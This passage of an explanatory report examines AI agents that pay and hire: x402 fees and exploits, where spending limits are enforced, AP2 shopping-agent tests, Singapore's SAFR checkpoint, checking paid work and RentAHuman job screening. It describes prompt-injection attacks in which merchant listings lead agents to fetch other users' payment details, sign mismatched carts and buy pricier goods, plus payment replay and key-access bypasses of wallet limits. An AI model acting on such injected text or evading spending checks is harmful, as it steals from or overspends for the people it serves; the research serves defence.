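The card fee on a $0.31 payment is about $0.309, which leaves the seller a tenth of a cent. On smaller payments, the fee exceeds the payment itself. The fee falls below a tenth of the payment only at about $4.23. The x402 payments that Jin and colleagues counted over 30 days averaged five and a half cents, and a card fee on that amount would be more than five times the payment.

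Figures from Ling, Zhou and colleagues, by contrast, imply a network fee of about a quarter of a cent per payment on the blockchain Base. That is still 25% of a one-cent sale, so the facilitator has to subsidise the cheapest purchases or recover the fee elsewhere. Stablecoin payments also reach the seller sooner. Card payments commonly take one to three business days to settle, while Ling, Chen and colleagues measured a median of 1.1 seconds for x402 payments on another blockchain, Arbitrum.

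Sellers can spread the card fee over many requests by selling credit in advance. A $10 top-up costs 59 cents in card fees and pays for a thousand one-cent requests. But the agent then needs an account with every seller, and its principal leaves money with each of them. Prepayment therefore works well for a service the agent uses every day but badly for one it has just discovered.

The main advantage of cards over plain x402 is that buyers have a way to get their money back. A cardholder who never received the goods can ask the issuing bank to reverse the charge, and the bank can do so through the card network even if the merchant objects. An x402 facilitator only passes payments on to sellers, so the buyer depends on the seller for a refund. Other developers offer add-ons such as x402r for refunds and PayCrow for escrow, so a principal should ask whether the seller accepts one.

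Few people would dispute a five-cent purchase, so the lack of refunds matters more when an agent buys something expensive or makes the same five-cent mistake ten thousand times. It seems reasonable to use x402 for small, frequent purchases under a firm daily budget and a card for the rest.

### Security tests of x402

Ling, Chen and colleagues looked for ways to get goods over x402 without paying properly. They found four flaws and reproduced them all, two on their own merchant and the other two on a live AI service run by the company Thirdweb.

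| Flaw | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The signature covers the seller and the amount, but not the item | 100 attempts to use a payment for one item to obtain another at the same price | All 100 worked |
| A seller may accept one payment for several simultaneous requests | 50 rounds of 20 requests, each round sharing one payment | In 6 per cent of rounds, the seller delivered twice and received one payment |
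| The seller checks the buyer's spending cap but does not reserve the money | 50 simultaneous requests against a small cap | The seller served all 50 and collected for 4, losing 98 per cent of the value |
| The seller delivers faster than the facilitator will settle | 50 requests a second against a limit of 10 settlements a second | The seller served all 50 and collected for 5, losing 87 per cent of the value |

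The two largest losses involve a variant of x402 called "upto", in which the buyer signs a maximum and the seller deducts the actual cost afterwards. This suits AI services, where the length of an answer isn't known in advance. The variant is rare, with only 39 listings in the registry the researchers examined, less than 1 per cent of the total after removing duplicates. Exposure to item-swapping is much more common, because 38 per cent of the websites in the registry sold several things at the same price. Item-swapping usually does less harm, since the seller still receives the right amount, but a buyer could use it to get past a stock limit or an identity check. The researchers measured how many sellers were exposed, not how many had been attacked.

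These losses fall mostly on sellers, so a principal's spending limits don't prevent them. Buyers face a related risk because an "upto" authorisation has no nonce for each deduction, so somebody who intercepts it can keep using it. With a $1 authorisation and a price of one cent, the researchers could make up to 99 unauthorised requests, and the attack succeeded in all ten trials. A principal should therefore treat the whole cap as money that might be lost.

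AI services also have a pricing problem that better code cannot remove. Before it answers, a reasoning model may produce "thinking" text that the seller pays for and the buyer never receives. Suppose the same visible answer costs the seller *C*min = 1 cent with little thinking and *C*max = 9 cents with a lot. If the price *P* depends only on the visible answer, a buyer whose question needed little thinking overpays by a factor of *P*/*C*min. A buyer who deliberately provoked a lot of thinking underpays by a factor of *C*max/*P*. Multiplying the two gives

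(*P*/*C*min) × (*C*max/*P*) = *C*max/*C*min = 9,

whatever the price. At least one of the factors must then be 3 or more. At a price of 3 cents, the honest buyer pays three times the cost and the other buyer pays a third of it. The seller could charge for the thinking itself, but then the buyer would have to trust the seller's count or find a way to audit it.

The four flaws are easier to fix. Ling, Chen and colleagues propose signing the whole request along with the amount, which would tie a payment to one item but requires a change to the protocol. Facilitators can lock a nonce while its payment is pending. Sellers can move the buyer's maximum payment into escrow before starting expensive work, much as a hotel puts a hold on a guest's card. The researchers also built defences that a seller can adopt alone, including collecting payment in instalments while the answer is being sent. These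 defences blocked all 500 of the researchers' attacks and made requests take about 3 per cent longer. A single facilitator handled payments for 195 of the 263 active sellers on Base, so a fix or a fault there could quickly affect most of them.

### Four limits and where they apply

A principal can cap each payment, set a daily budget, list the payees an agent may use, or require a person to approve payments above some threshold. How well these limits work depends on where they are enforced. A limit in the agent's instructions is just part of the text the model reads, and a deceived agent may ignore it. Outside the model, a wallet can refuse to sign a payment that breaks a rule, and a bank can decline one.

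In this example, an agent's wallet holds $500 and its principal wants it to spend at most $20 a day. A hostile web page leads the agent to pay out as much as it can, and the principal notices at the end of the day. The table shows the most the principal could lose, assuming the person asked to approve a payment refuses it.

| Limit in force | Limit only in the agent's instructions | Limit enforced by the wallet or bank |
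|---|---|---|
| $2 per payment | $500 | $500, in 250 payments |
| Human approval above $5 | $500 | $500, in 100 payments of $5 |
| Approved payees only | $500 | $500, in unwanted purchases from approved sellers; nothing to anyone else |
| $20 a day | $500 | $20 |
| All four | $500 | $20, in unwanted purchases from approved sellers |

Only the daily budget limits total spending. A cap on each payment slows an attacker, who has to make 250 payments instead of one, but software can do that in a few minutes. Approval thresholds have the same weakness, and a threshold low enough to matter would send the principal too many requests to approve five-cent purchases. Unlike the budget, the list of payees keeps money from going to strangers, but it fails if the attacker is on the list, which is quite possible when the attacker is a seller.

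The wallet and the bank have the same figures in the table, but a principal who paid by card might recover some of the loss by disputing the payment. If the agent can read the wallet's secret key, it can sign a payment with other software and bypass the wallet's rule. The key therefore has to be in a separate signing service, or the money in a smart contract that checks the limit itself. Jin and colleagues classified 377 problems that developers had reported in projects of this kind, and missing security controls were the most common. To fix authorisation failures, developers typically moved the signing key out of the agent's reach or added a permission or confirmation step. Across all categories, only 54.5 per cent of the reports received a substantive response.

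Losses can exceed a daily budget in other ways. If the budget resets at midnight, a deceived agent can spend $20 just before and another $20 just after, so counting spending over any 24-hour period is safer. The wallet should also count a payment when it signs, not when the payment settles. Otherwise the agent could sign fifty authorisations of $2 in the second before the first one settles, and the principal would lose $100 under a $20 budget. An operator who runs five wallets with separate $20 budgets risks $100 a day.

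A simple alternative is to keep only $20 in the agent's wallet and top it up to $20 each morning. This needs no rule that could fail, but a company with a thousand agents would have $20,000 idle in their wallets. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Need Permissioned Funding Sources. Not Company Bank Accounts* (2026) argues that companies should keep their money in one place and give agents only permission to spend it. A control layer would check the agent's identity, limits, payee and purpose, then choose between a card, a stablecoin and a bank transfer. This is more convenient, but a fault in the control layer could expose far more than $20.

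An agent can also obey a limit without doing what the principal wanted. Singapore's Nanyang Technological University (NTU, 2026) recounts a speaker's example in which a user asks an agent to buy 100 pens for less than $10 each. The agent finds an offer at $8, then proposes buying 1,000 pens at $4 each and reselling the other 900. The price per pen is well within the limit, but the bill would rise from $800 to $4,000, which a cap on total spending would catch.

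### Tests on deceived shopping agents

The hostile web page in the $20 example is a case of prompt injection, in which an agent treats an outsider's text as an instruction from its principal. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) tested this on an AP2 shopping agent and concluded that mandates protect the execution of a payment but not the reasoning behind it. The evidence is thin because the test consisted of ten trials of one task, buying basketball shoes.

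Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) ran a much larger study in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*. They assumed an honest user and a dishonest merchant who controls only the text of its own listings, and tested the Google models that AP2's sample agents use by default. The agent looked up another user's payment methods in 90 per cent of trials. In 56 per cent, it built a validly signed cart that did not match what the user had been shown, and in 73.3 per cent, it switched from a cheaper product to a more expensive one.

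The last of these results is the most worrying for anyone relying on better models. The merchant gave no instruction, only a factual claim about stock or about how one product related to another, so a model trained to reject hidden commands would find none. The tactic worked to some degree on all seventeen Google models tested, on three unrelated agent frameworks and on Google's consumer assistant. It succeeded against one model from another company only 1.2 per cent of the time, which suggests that training can help. But neither price nor general ability predicted which models would resist, so a principal cannot rely on a more expensive model for protection.

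AP2's designers write in their security document that "preventing prompt injection attacks is infeasible", and they rely on the constraints in mandates to contain the damage. Yet Louck and colleagues found that Google's sample agent for purchases with the user present leaves the constraints out, and that AP2's software finds no violation when the list of constraints is empty. A developer who starts from this sample gets signed mandates with no limits. An overseer should read a few of a system's mandates before accepting that it is safe because it uses AP2.

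Constraints also allow any bad purchase that fits within them, such as the agent in the $20 example buying an $18 item when a $12 one would have done. Louck and colleagues propose a further check that compares every line of the cart with the listing the user saw and ties each request for payment details to the session that made it. In their tests, the check blocked the theft of payment details and the mismatched carts without stopping any legitimate purchase. It could not detect the overpriced product as an attack, because the cart was accurate. It could only prompt the user to confirm spending they had not authorised, and a budget stated at the start made most of these prompts unnecessary.

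Aviv and colleagues catalogued 48 threats to AP2 and rated eight of them high in at least one configuration. They demonstrated all eight on the system they had built. Both studies show what an attacker could do to these agents, but they did not measure how often real merchants try it.

### Singapore's checkpoint before the money moves

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank, has proposed that financial institutions check each of an agent's actions before carrying it out. It published the proposal, Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), on 3 July 2026. According to PYMNTS's *Your Bank's AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip* (2026), eight companies helped develop it, including JPMorganChase, Visa, Mastercard and the stablecoin issuer Circle.

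Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* describes how the checkpoint works. Each proposed action comes with a structured record of what the agent intends to do, why, and on what evidence. The institution first matches the agent to an entry in its registry, then checks the action against a rulebook that combines the law, its own policies and the customer's mandate. The action then goes ahead, goes ahead but is flagged for review, waits for a person's decision, or is refused. Every decision is recorded in a log that nobody can alter undetected.

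For the agent with the $20 budget, a $2 payment to an approved seller would be made automatically, a $15 payment to a new seller might need the principal's approval, and a $25 payment would be refused. The deceived agent could not exceed the budget, because the check happens outside the model, but an $18 purchase from an approved seller would probably still pass. The record of the agent's reasons is less reliable than the budget check, because an agent misled about a product would sincerely report the false claim as its evidence.

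Institutions do not have to adopt any of this. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) says SAFR is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of what supervisors expect. MAS is separately completing broader guidelines on AI risk, and told Singapore's parliament on 5 August that these cover agents.

On 19 November, its managing director, Chia Der Jiun, advised consumers not to share their logins with agents, because a bank cannot tell whether an agent is under the customer's control or acting within its instructions (Goh, 2026, *Don't give AI agents your financial accounts login details*). A full login may also let an agent raise the limit meant to restrain it.

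MAS plans a "know your agent" protocol that would let a bank check whom an agent represents, what it may do, and how reliable it is. The bank could then set terms and give the agent a separate channel with fewer powers than the customer's own login. MAS is also setting up a trial in which a bank or payment company checks the identity and authority of customers' agents before they pay with stablecoins or digital versions of bank deposits. This would extend a bank's checks to stablecoin payments, but only those made through a participating firm, and an agent that holds its own key can still pay over x402 without going through one.

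## Checking that paid work was done

A payment can stay within budget and reach the right seller even when the work is worthless. Checking the work is difficult because buyers pay for answers they don't already have. Requesters on Mechanical Turk bought thousands of small answers from strangers, so they needed ways to check work without redoing all of it. Their methods are still in use, but most assume that workers make different mistakes, which is less true when workers consult the same language model.

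### Test questions, votes and estimates of reliability

A requester can mix in questions whose answers it already knows. Suppose it hides ten yes/no test questions among each worker's tasks and rejects anyone who gets fewer than eight right. Someone who guesses at random passes only about 5 per cent of the time. But a worker who is right 80 per cent of the time fails about a third of the time, so the requester loses many decent workers. A longer test better separates decent workers from guessers, but the requester pays for more answers it already has. Workers who share information with each other can learn which questions are tests.

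Another method is to give the same task to several workers and take the majority answer. This needs no known answers, but three workers cost three times as much as one. In *Quality Management on Amazon Mechanical Turk*, Ipeirotis, Provost and Wang (2010) observed that most requesters relied on repetition and warned that it was "not a panacea", because heavy repetition is expensive. They wanted requesters to estimate each worker's quality to identify and block poor workers.

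The standard way to estimate workers' error rates when nobody knows the true answers comes from medicine. Dawid and Skene (1979) developed it in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* to estimate how often the people compiling patient records made mistakes. The method starts with a rough guess at the answers, such as the majority vote. It then uses that guess to estimate each worker's error rates, uses those rates to improve the guess, and repeats both steps until the numbers stop changing, as described in Toloka's *crowdkit.aggregation.classification.dawid skene.DawidSkene*.

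In the step that improves the guess, the probability that the true answer is *c* is proportional to

*p*(*c*) × *e*₁(*y*₁ | *c*) × *e*₂(*y*₂ | *c*) × …

Here *p*(*c*) is how common the answer *c* is overall, and *e*₁(*y*₁ | *c*) is the probability that worker 1 gives the answer *y*₁ when the truth is *c*. Suppose a worker who is right 90 per cent of the time says yes, two workers who are each right 60 per cent of the time say no, and both answers are equally common. The first worker's answer favours yes by 0.9/0.1 = 9 to 1, and the other two answers together favour no by (0.6/0.4)² = 2.25 to 1. The combined odds are 9/2.25 = 4 to 1 in favour of yes, whereas a majority vote would give no.

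The method can also correct a consistent bias. Ipeirotis (2011) gave the example of workers classifying web pages by whether advertisers would find them objectionable. If a strict worker flags every mildly rude page, the requester can learn to discount those flags, but a worker who marks every page as fine provides no information.

The formula multiplies the workers' probabilities together, which is correct only if their mistakes are independent. A majority vote also loses much of its value if their mistakes are not independent.

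### What copying does to a vote

Suppose three workers answer a yes/no question, each is right 80 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

Now suppose each worker independently has a 46 per cent chance of pasting in a language model's answer. Assume that they all use the same model, which gives them all the same answer and is also right 80 per cent of the time, and that its mistakes are unrelated to the workers' own.

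If no more than one worker pastes, the requester still has three independent answers, and the majority is right 89.6 per cent of the time. If two or three paste, the model's answer wins the vote, and it is right 80 per cent of the time. The chance that at least two paste is 3 × 0.46² × 0.54 + 0.46³, or about 0.44, so the majority is right with probability

0.56 × 0.896 + 0.44 × 0.8 ≈ 0.854

If all three paste, the figure falls to 80 per cent, and the requester has paid three people for one model's answer.

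Hiring more workers does not solve this. The table shows how often the majority is right under the same assumptions.

| Workers | Nobody pastes | Each has a 46% chance of pasting | Everybody pastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 89.6% | 85.4% | 80% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 86.6% | 80% |
| 9 | 98.0% | 86.6% | 80% |
| 101 | nearly 100% | 81.7% | 80% |

In the middle column, the largest crowd does worse than the smallest. When the model is wrong, only workers who did not paste and got the answer right cast correct votes. On average, these make up 43 per cent of the votes (0.54 × 0.8). A small crowd may still reach a correct majority by luck, but a large one almost never will. Under these assumptions, a very large crowd is no better than the model once more than 37.5 per cent of workers paste.

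Copied errors also make agreement between workers less reassuring. When three independent workers give the same answer, that answer is wrong about 1.5 per cent of the time. The figure rises to 6 per cent if each worker has a 46 per cent chance of pasting, and to 20 per cent if they all paste.

No individual worker became less accurate in this example, so test questions would show nothing unusual. Dawid and Skene's method could make things worse, because workers who paste answers agree with one another and so look reliable. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) notes that such estimates typically assume independent errors and fail when errors are shared. People make some of the same mistakes even without AI, for instance on trick questions, so even the 89.6 per cent is optimistic.

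### How many workers use AI

The 46 per cent comes from a small study at EPFL, a Swiss technical university. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) paid Mechanical Turk workers $1 to condense the abstract of a medical paper into about 100 words. Forty-four workers produced 46 usable summaries around 1 June 2023. The researchers had trained a classifier on summaries that people wrote for an earlier study and summaries that ChatGPT wrote from the same instructions. The classifier was about 99 per cent accurate on held-out examples.

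The classifier gave each new summary a probability of being AI-written. Of the 46 summaries, 21 (46 per cent) scored above 50 per cent, and 15 (33 per cent) scored above 98 per cent. The well-known range of 33 to 46 per cent therefore reflects two cut-offs, and the statistical uncertainty is wider, from 20 to 61 per cent. Keystroke records supported the classifier, which labelled all five summaries typed without pasting as human-written.

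The Next Web reported this as up to 46 per cent of Mechanical Turk's workers using AI, but the study covered only one task, which suited ChatGPT very well. In July 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, repeated the study with 168 workers on Prolific, a platform for research participants, and estimated that about a third used AI. The AI summaries kept more of the essential keywords than the human ones but were much more alike. They might satisfy a requester who only wants a good summary, but they are useless to one who wants to know how people summarise or who relies on independent answers.

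Later studies give very different figures.

In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) describe a survey about drones that they ran in July and August 2025. They flagged people who both copied survey questions and pasted in outside text, who pasted an answer to every open question, or who admitted using AI.

Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, looked for agents that complete a whole survey. They tried twelve tests on 211 people in person and on several AI agents, and kept the five that agents often failed and people rarely failed. Of the people, 2.4 per cent failed at least one of the five.

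Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a third study, which Prolific funded and which used Prolific's own detection tool.

| Study | What it counted | Mechanical Turk | Other platforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and Malkin | Signs that a respondent used AI | 83.7% of 49 people | 8% of 50 people on Prolific |
| Zhang, Walatka and colleagues | Failing any of five tests for agents | 41% of 100 people | 6% on Prolific to 19.6% on Qualtrics |
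| Prolific-funded study | Responses flagged as probably not human | About 16% of 400 | Under 1% of about 4,800, from twelve companies |

The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) distinguish people who ask a chatbot for help from agents that work alone, and argue that critics of online surveys have confused the two. Two of the five signatories have worked for or advised Prolific, but the distinction is sound. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues say their tests may miss people who use AI to improve their own answers, and such people make up much of Xu and Malkin's count.

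Prolific's stake in the third study is a bigger problem. Sean Westwood, a political scientist who had shown that an agent could pass common survey checks, objected that outsiders could not examine the detection tool. Still, university researchers using published tests also found a low rate on Prolific, not statistically different from the rate among people tested in person. There were probably few autonomous agents answering surveys there. Mechanical Turk did worst in all three studies, but it has closed, and some of its workers have moved to the platforms that did better.

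### Whether a buyer can tell

Many requesters still rely on their own judgement. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, a 2026 survey of 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, 44 said they had seen AI-generated answers. The most common clue was a style that sounded like AI. Such clues are weaker when a worker edits the text or asks the model to write plainly.

How a respondent works is often more revealing. The best test in Zhang, Walatka and colleagues' study looked for typing that was too fast or too even, too few keystrokes, or unnatural pasting. Other tests hid an instruction in transparent text, which software reads but people do not see, or asked for knowledge that hardly any person would have. Together the five tests caught every agent whose designers had not seen them, but none of the runs by an agent whose designer knew the tests and could practise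 on the survey. That agent cost $6.23 to complete a survey that paid $1, and took almost three times as long as a person. It would lose money on surveys but not on a $20 job, and models may become cheaper to run. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues recommend changing the tests regularly so that nobody can prepare for them.

Requesters can also try to prevent AI use, with mixed results. In a second experiment on Prolific with 720 workers, Veselovsky and colleagues asked some workers directly not to use AI and showed them the text as an image so they could not copy it. Estimated AI use fell from 27.6 to 15.9 per cent, but a direct request made the remaining human summaries slightly worse. When Xu and Malkin disabled pasting on Mechanical Turk, 29 per cent of respondents gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question. Disabling pasting also removes one of the best signs of AI use. *Recognising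 and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2026) lists ten kinds of countermeasure, each with a drawback. Live video sessions, for example, give the most certainty but take a lot of staff time.

Multiple-choice answers have no writing style that could reveal whether a worker used a model. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes a check that compares workers' answers with a model's. If the task is to label comments as rude or polite, the requester has a model label them too, then looks at the comments the model called rude. Within that group, a worker gains a point when their label for a comment matches another worker's label for the same comment, and loses a point when it matches the other worker's label for a different comment. Two workers who pasted the model's answers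 said "rude" every time, so their gains and losses cancel out. Two workers who read the comments should agree more often about the same comment than about different ones, which gives them a positive score.

The method was the most robust of those the researchers compared, but the cheaters in their tests were simulated. It also needs a model whose answers resemble the ones workers are pasting. A worker who reads the comments and strategically blends the model's answers with their own could still escape detection. The researchers say that catching this may require many answers the requester knows to be correct.

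### Telling a smart contract that the work is done

On Mechanical Turk, the person who checked an answer could approve the payment directly. A smart contract that holds a payment in escrow has to rely on an oracle or another trusted wallet to report on the work, and Gong lists oracle integrity among the problems that blockchain automation does not solve. For example, a courier's tracking system could report that a parcel arrived even if the box was empty.

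The code also needs a rule for when no message arrives. If the money goes back to the buyer, a dishonest buyer can take the work and stay silent. If it goes to the seller, a dishonest seller can send rubbish and hope nobody looks before the deadline. Paying the seller by default is risky for a principal whose agent buys hundreds of small things a day.

Someone therefore has to judge the work and report the result. The main options differ in cost and in how they fail.

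| Who reports | Cost | Main ways it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer | The buyer's time | The buyer rejects good work and keeps it |
| Jurors who have put down deposits | Pay for several people | Jurors copy one another, or one party controls several of them |
| A language model | Usually much less than a human checker | It shares the seller's mistakes, or text in the work manipulates it |
| Someone who repeats the computation | Up to the full cost of the job again | Honest runs differ, or the checker skips the work |

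Letting buyers approve or reject work, as Mechanical Turk does, suits small jobs from buyers who will need the same sellers again. A contract could discourage false rejections by destroying the payment whenever the buyer rejects the work, so that the buyer gains nothing by lying. But a buyer who honestly rejected bad work would also lose the money.

Jurors have no stake in the sale, but their time costs money. At $15 an hour, three jurors who each spend five minutes on a case cost $3.75, which is too much for checking a 50-cent translation. If they hear only disputes, and buyers dispute 2 per cent of jobs, the average falls to 7.5 cents per job. The contract cannot verify which verdict is right, so it typically rewards jurors who vote with the majority and takes money from those who don't. A juror then does best by predicting how the others will vote, which is easy to do by asking a popular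 chatbot.

An attacker can also try to gain control of the jury. If one party controls 30 per cent of a large pool and the contract draws three jurors at random, it gets a majority 21.6 per cent of the time. Drawing nine jurors cuts this to 9.9 per cent but triples the cost of the jury. *TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a mixed system in which programs, language models and human experts vote with money at stake. The system is designed to give correct results, under certain assumptions, with up to 30 per cent of participants dishonest. In benchmark tests it was 72.4 per cent accurate, which was better than the alternatives tested but not good enough to decide a large payment alone.

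Using language models as judges saves most of the jurors' pay, and a buyer might hope that a panel of models from different companies would be nearly as independent as a human jury. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven developers on questions about what a sentence implies. If *k* judges have an average correlation φ between their errors, the panel is worth

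*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × φ)

independent votes. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, that is 9 / 4.13, or about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never take it past 2.6. The panel was right 72.0 per cent of the time and its best single member 71.8 per cent. Established ways of weighting the votes, including Dawid and Skene's, recovered at most 11 per cent of the accuracy lost to shared errors.

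A model checking another model's work may miss mistakes that both would make, and better models may not fix this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent by chance, and the more accurate models had more similar errors. A model acting as judge also overrated weaker models, particularly those from its own developer. A buyer should therefore avoid judging a seller's work with the model that produced it, though using a model from another developer may help only a little. Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families made their errors less correlated but barely changed how often both accepted the same false claim.

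A buyer can cheaply check judges for errors without knowing the correct answers. The buyer asks two judges whether one number in a report is larger than another, and separately whether it is smaller. If both judges say yes to both questions, they share at least one error, because the number can't be both larger and smaller. The check doesn't detect errors when the judges consistently choose the same wrong answer.

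Repeating the work is more reliable when the job is a fixed computation, such as converting a file or adding up sales records. A checker runs the same program on the same data and compares the results. Checking every job roughly doubles the cost, but a deposit makes it possible to check only some. Suppose a job pays *P*, honest work costs the seller *c*, and a seller caught cheating loses both the payment and a deposit *D*. If the checker repeats a random share *r* of jobs, cheating does not pay when

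*r* × (*P* + *D*) > *c*.

For a $1 job that costs 80 cents to do honestly, a $19 deposit and a check on one job in twenty are enough to deter cheating, because the expected penalty is $1 and the seller can save at most 80 cents by cheating. The checks add about 4 cents per job if checking a job costs the same as doing it.

Checking work by running it again and comparing the results fails for much of what agents sell. A language model can produce different text from the same input even when the seller is honest, because it chooses words partly at random and different hardware rounds numbers differently. The parties can agree on fixed settings and identical hardware, but fewer sellers could then take part. A match also shows only that the seller ran the program, and the program may not have suited the buyer's purpose. If cheating is rare, a lazy checker can report a match every time without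 running anything. The buyer can guard against this by occasionally submitting a result it knows to be wrong, much as requesters planted test questions for workers. The validation registry planned for ERC-8004 would make such verdicts public, but it would not ensure that checkers had rerun the work.

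## Screening the jobs agents give to people and protecting those who take them

The checks that protect buyers do little for workers hired by agents. A worker may do the job properly and never get paid, or may learn later that the job was part of a fraud. Someone has to screen jobs before workers take them and handle complaints afterwards. Most of the evidence on how this works when agents do the hiring comes from one site, RentAHuman.

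### How an agent hires through RentAHuman

Alexander Liteplo, a software engineer, and Patricia Tani opened RentAHuman on 1 February 2026 so that AI agents could hire people for physical tasks, such as collecting a parcel or photographing a shop. *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are 'Meatworkers'* (Becher, 2026) and *Rentahuman*, API Evangelist's profile of the site's API, describe a hire roughly as follows.

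1. A developer connects an agent to the site through its API or through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to give language models access to outside tools.
2. The agent searches workers' profiles by skill, location and hourly rate.
3. It messages one person directly or posts a "bounty", a public listing with the task, the pay and the proof required. Workers apply and the agent picks one.
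4. The requester puts the pay in escrow with the platform, by card or in USDC.
5. The worker does the job and uploads proof, often a photo that records the time and place.
6. The agent compares the proof with the task and releases the money.

A person can take over any of the agent's steps. *La inteligencia artificial llevaba años amenazando con quitarnos el trabajo* (Parolari, 2026) notes that the site's documentation provides for a person to approve payments. But where the agent decides alone, the worker depends heavily on its judgement. Under the site's rules, workers get paid only once the agent is fully satisfied, according to heise online's *Rent a human*.

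Few jobs seem to come from an agent acting alone. Pérez Colomé's *Hire a human* (2026) quotes Liteplo as saying that humans who run or use agents post most of the listings. The Hungarian artist Peter Weiler, for example, paid someone $70 to stand in central Budapest for two hours with a sign saying that an AI had hired them. Another requester, who gave no reason, paid €9 for someone to walk in circles outside Porto's city hall for ten minutes and record a video. The Porto job was probably harmless, but the person who took it had no way to check that.

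### Sign-ups and filled jobs

RentAHuman reported 539,000 registered workers within two weeks. Becher put the total above 590,000 on 11 March, by which time workers had filled about 5,500 jobs, according to Tani. Even if each job had gone to a different person, fewer than one in a hundred workers would have had one. RentAHuman's homepage now advertises more than 787,000 profiles but gives no count of completed jobs.

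Some of those profiles belong to people who cannot take the jobs. Jurist's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) recounts how its writer, an Iranian lawyer, learned while registering that bounties were not available in Iran. Others get no offers. Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) describes a reporter earning nothing, and Parolari mentions users who received hardly any proposals or had trouble getting paid.

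Becher also cites 11,300 "active bounties", or about one for every 50 workers, but the site may have been counting places for workers instead of listings. On 20 February, its homepage showed 12,049 bounties. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, downloaded every public listing that day and found 303, with 12,049 places in total. A single listing could have 500 places for people to follow a social media account. There were about 1,800 registered workers for each listing.

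Some of the site's early income may have come from the workers. According to Liteplo's profile in Y Combinator's *RentAHuman*, the site had $20,000 in monthly recurring revenue after two weeks. Becher reports that workers could pay $9.99 a month for a verified account, while requesters paid a commission but no subscription. If "recurring" has its usual meaning here, the reported revenue would equal about 2,000 workers' subscriptions.

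### What the February listings asked for

Mehta and Deshkumar wanted to know how many of the 303 listings came from software and how many were abusive. RentAHuman gives each requester an ID whose prefix depends on how they connected. Of the listings, 204 came through the website, 52 through API keys and 47 through MCP. The API and MCP listings, which the researchers group as programmatic channels, made up 32.7 per cent of the listings and came from only 28 accounts.

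A separate field was supposed to show what kind of requester had posted the job. It was set to "human" for 300 of the 303 listings, including all 99 from programmatic channels, so workers could not use it to tell whether software had posted a job.

Posting a job through a programmatic channel does not prove that an AI agent thought of it, because a person can use an API key and an agent can use the website. But some of the posting was clearly automated. One account posted 20 listings under three names, with a median gap of 28 seconds. Some listings told workers to send their results to 127.0.0.1, an address every computer uses for itself, so probably nobody had read these listings before they went up.

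The two researchers independently labelled each listing as abusive or not, discussed any disagreements, and treated a listing as harmless if they still could not agree. They sorted the abusive listings into six classes.

| Kind of job | Listings | Median pay |
|---|---|---|
| Opening accounts in bulk for someone else | 8 | $13 |
| Posing as another person at work | 4 | $60 an hour |
| Gathering information about places or people | 12 | $10 |
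| Paid activity on social media | 5 | $1 |
| Help with getting past a login check | 1 | $60 |
| Sign-ups that earn someone a referral reward | 5 | $4 |

The largest class is also the most doubtful. It includes photographing a glacier, phoning a public library to confirm its opening hours, and bringing a cold drink to a man at a venue in Barcelona. Mehta and Deshkumar reasonably warn that someone could use the same method to prepare a crime, but that risk doesn't make these jobs abusive.

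The demand for abusive work also predates agents. Earlier studies that Mehta and Deshkumar cite found that about 30 per cent of jobs on the freelance site Freelancer.com involved abuse such as bulk account creation. RentAHuman's share was lower, although the studies may define abuse differently. The new risk is that software can recruit people for such work quickly and without a human intermediary.

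Several of the paper's figures conflict. The six classes add up to 35 listings, but the test of screening rules includes 51 abusive ones, so at least 16 have no class. The paper also reports that 97.4 per cent of listings (295 of 303) were at least partly filled, although 168 were still open and 50 had been cancelled. The 295 appears to be the number of places filled, which would be 2.4 per cent of the 12,049 on offer, but elsewhere the paper gives a fill rate of 0.8 per cent. It also gives two totals for applications, 50,953 and 29,953. Whichever figures are right, very few applicants got a job.

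### Seven rules for screening listings

RentAHuman did not seem to screen jobs at the time. According to Mehta and Deshkumar, listings that openly sought a hundred new accounts stayed up for their full term, and several problematic listings carried the site's "certified" badge.

The researchers wrote seven simple rules to see what basic screening would have caught. Five flagged wording about creating accounts, sharing passwords, bypassing login checks, impersonating someone or following social media pages. The sixth flagged requests to talk or pay outside the platform, and the seventh flagged listings that offered many places at a low price. Together the rules flagged 52 listings, of which the researchers labelled 51 abusive and one harmless.

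This result probably overstates how well the rules work. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote the rules after labelling the listings and tested them on the same ones. They present this order as a safeguard because it kept the rules from influencing the original labels, but it also let them fit the rules to abuse they had already seen. They then re-examined two borderline listings that the rules had flagged and counted both as abusive. Otherwise, there would have been three false alarms instead of one. They also left obvious spam and test posts out of the count of false alarms.

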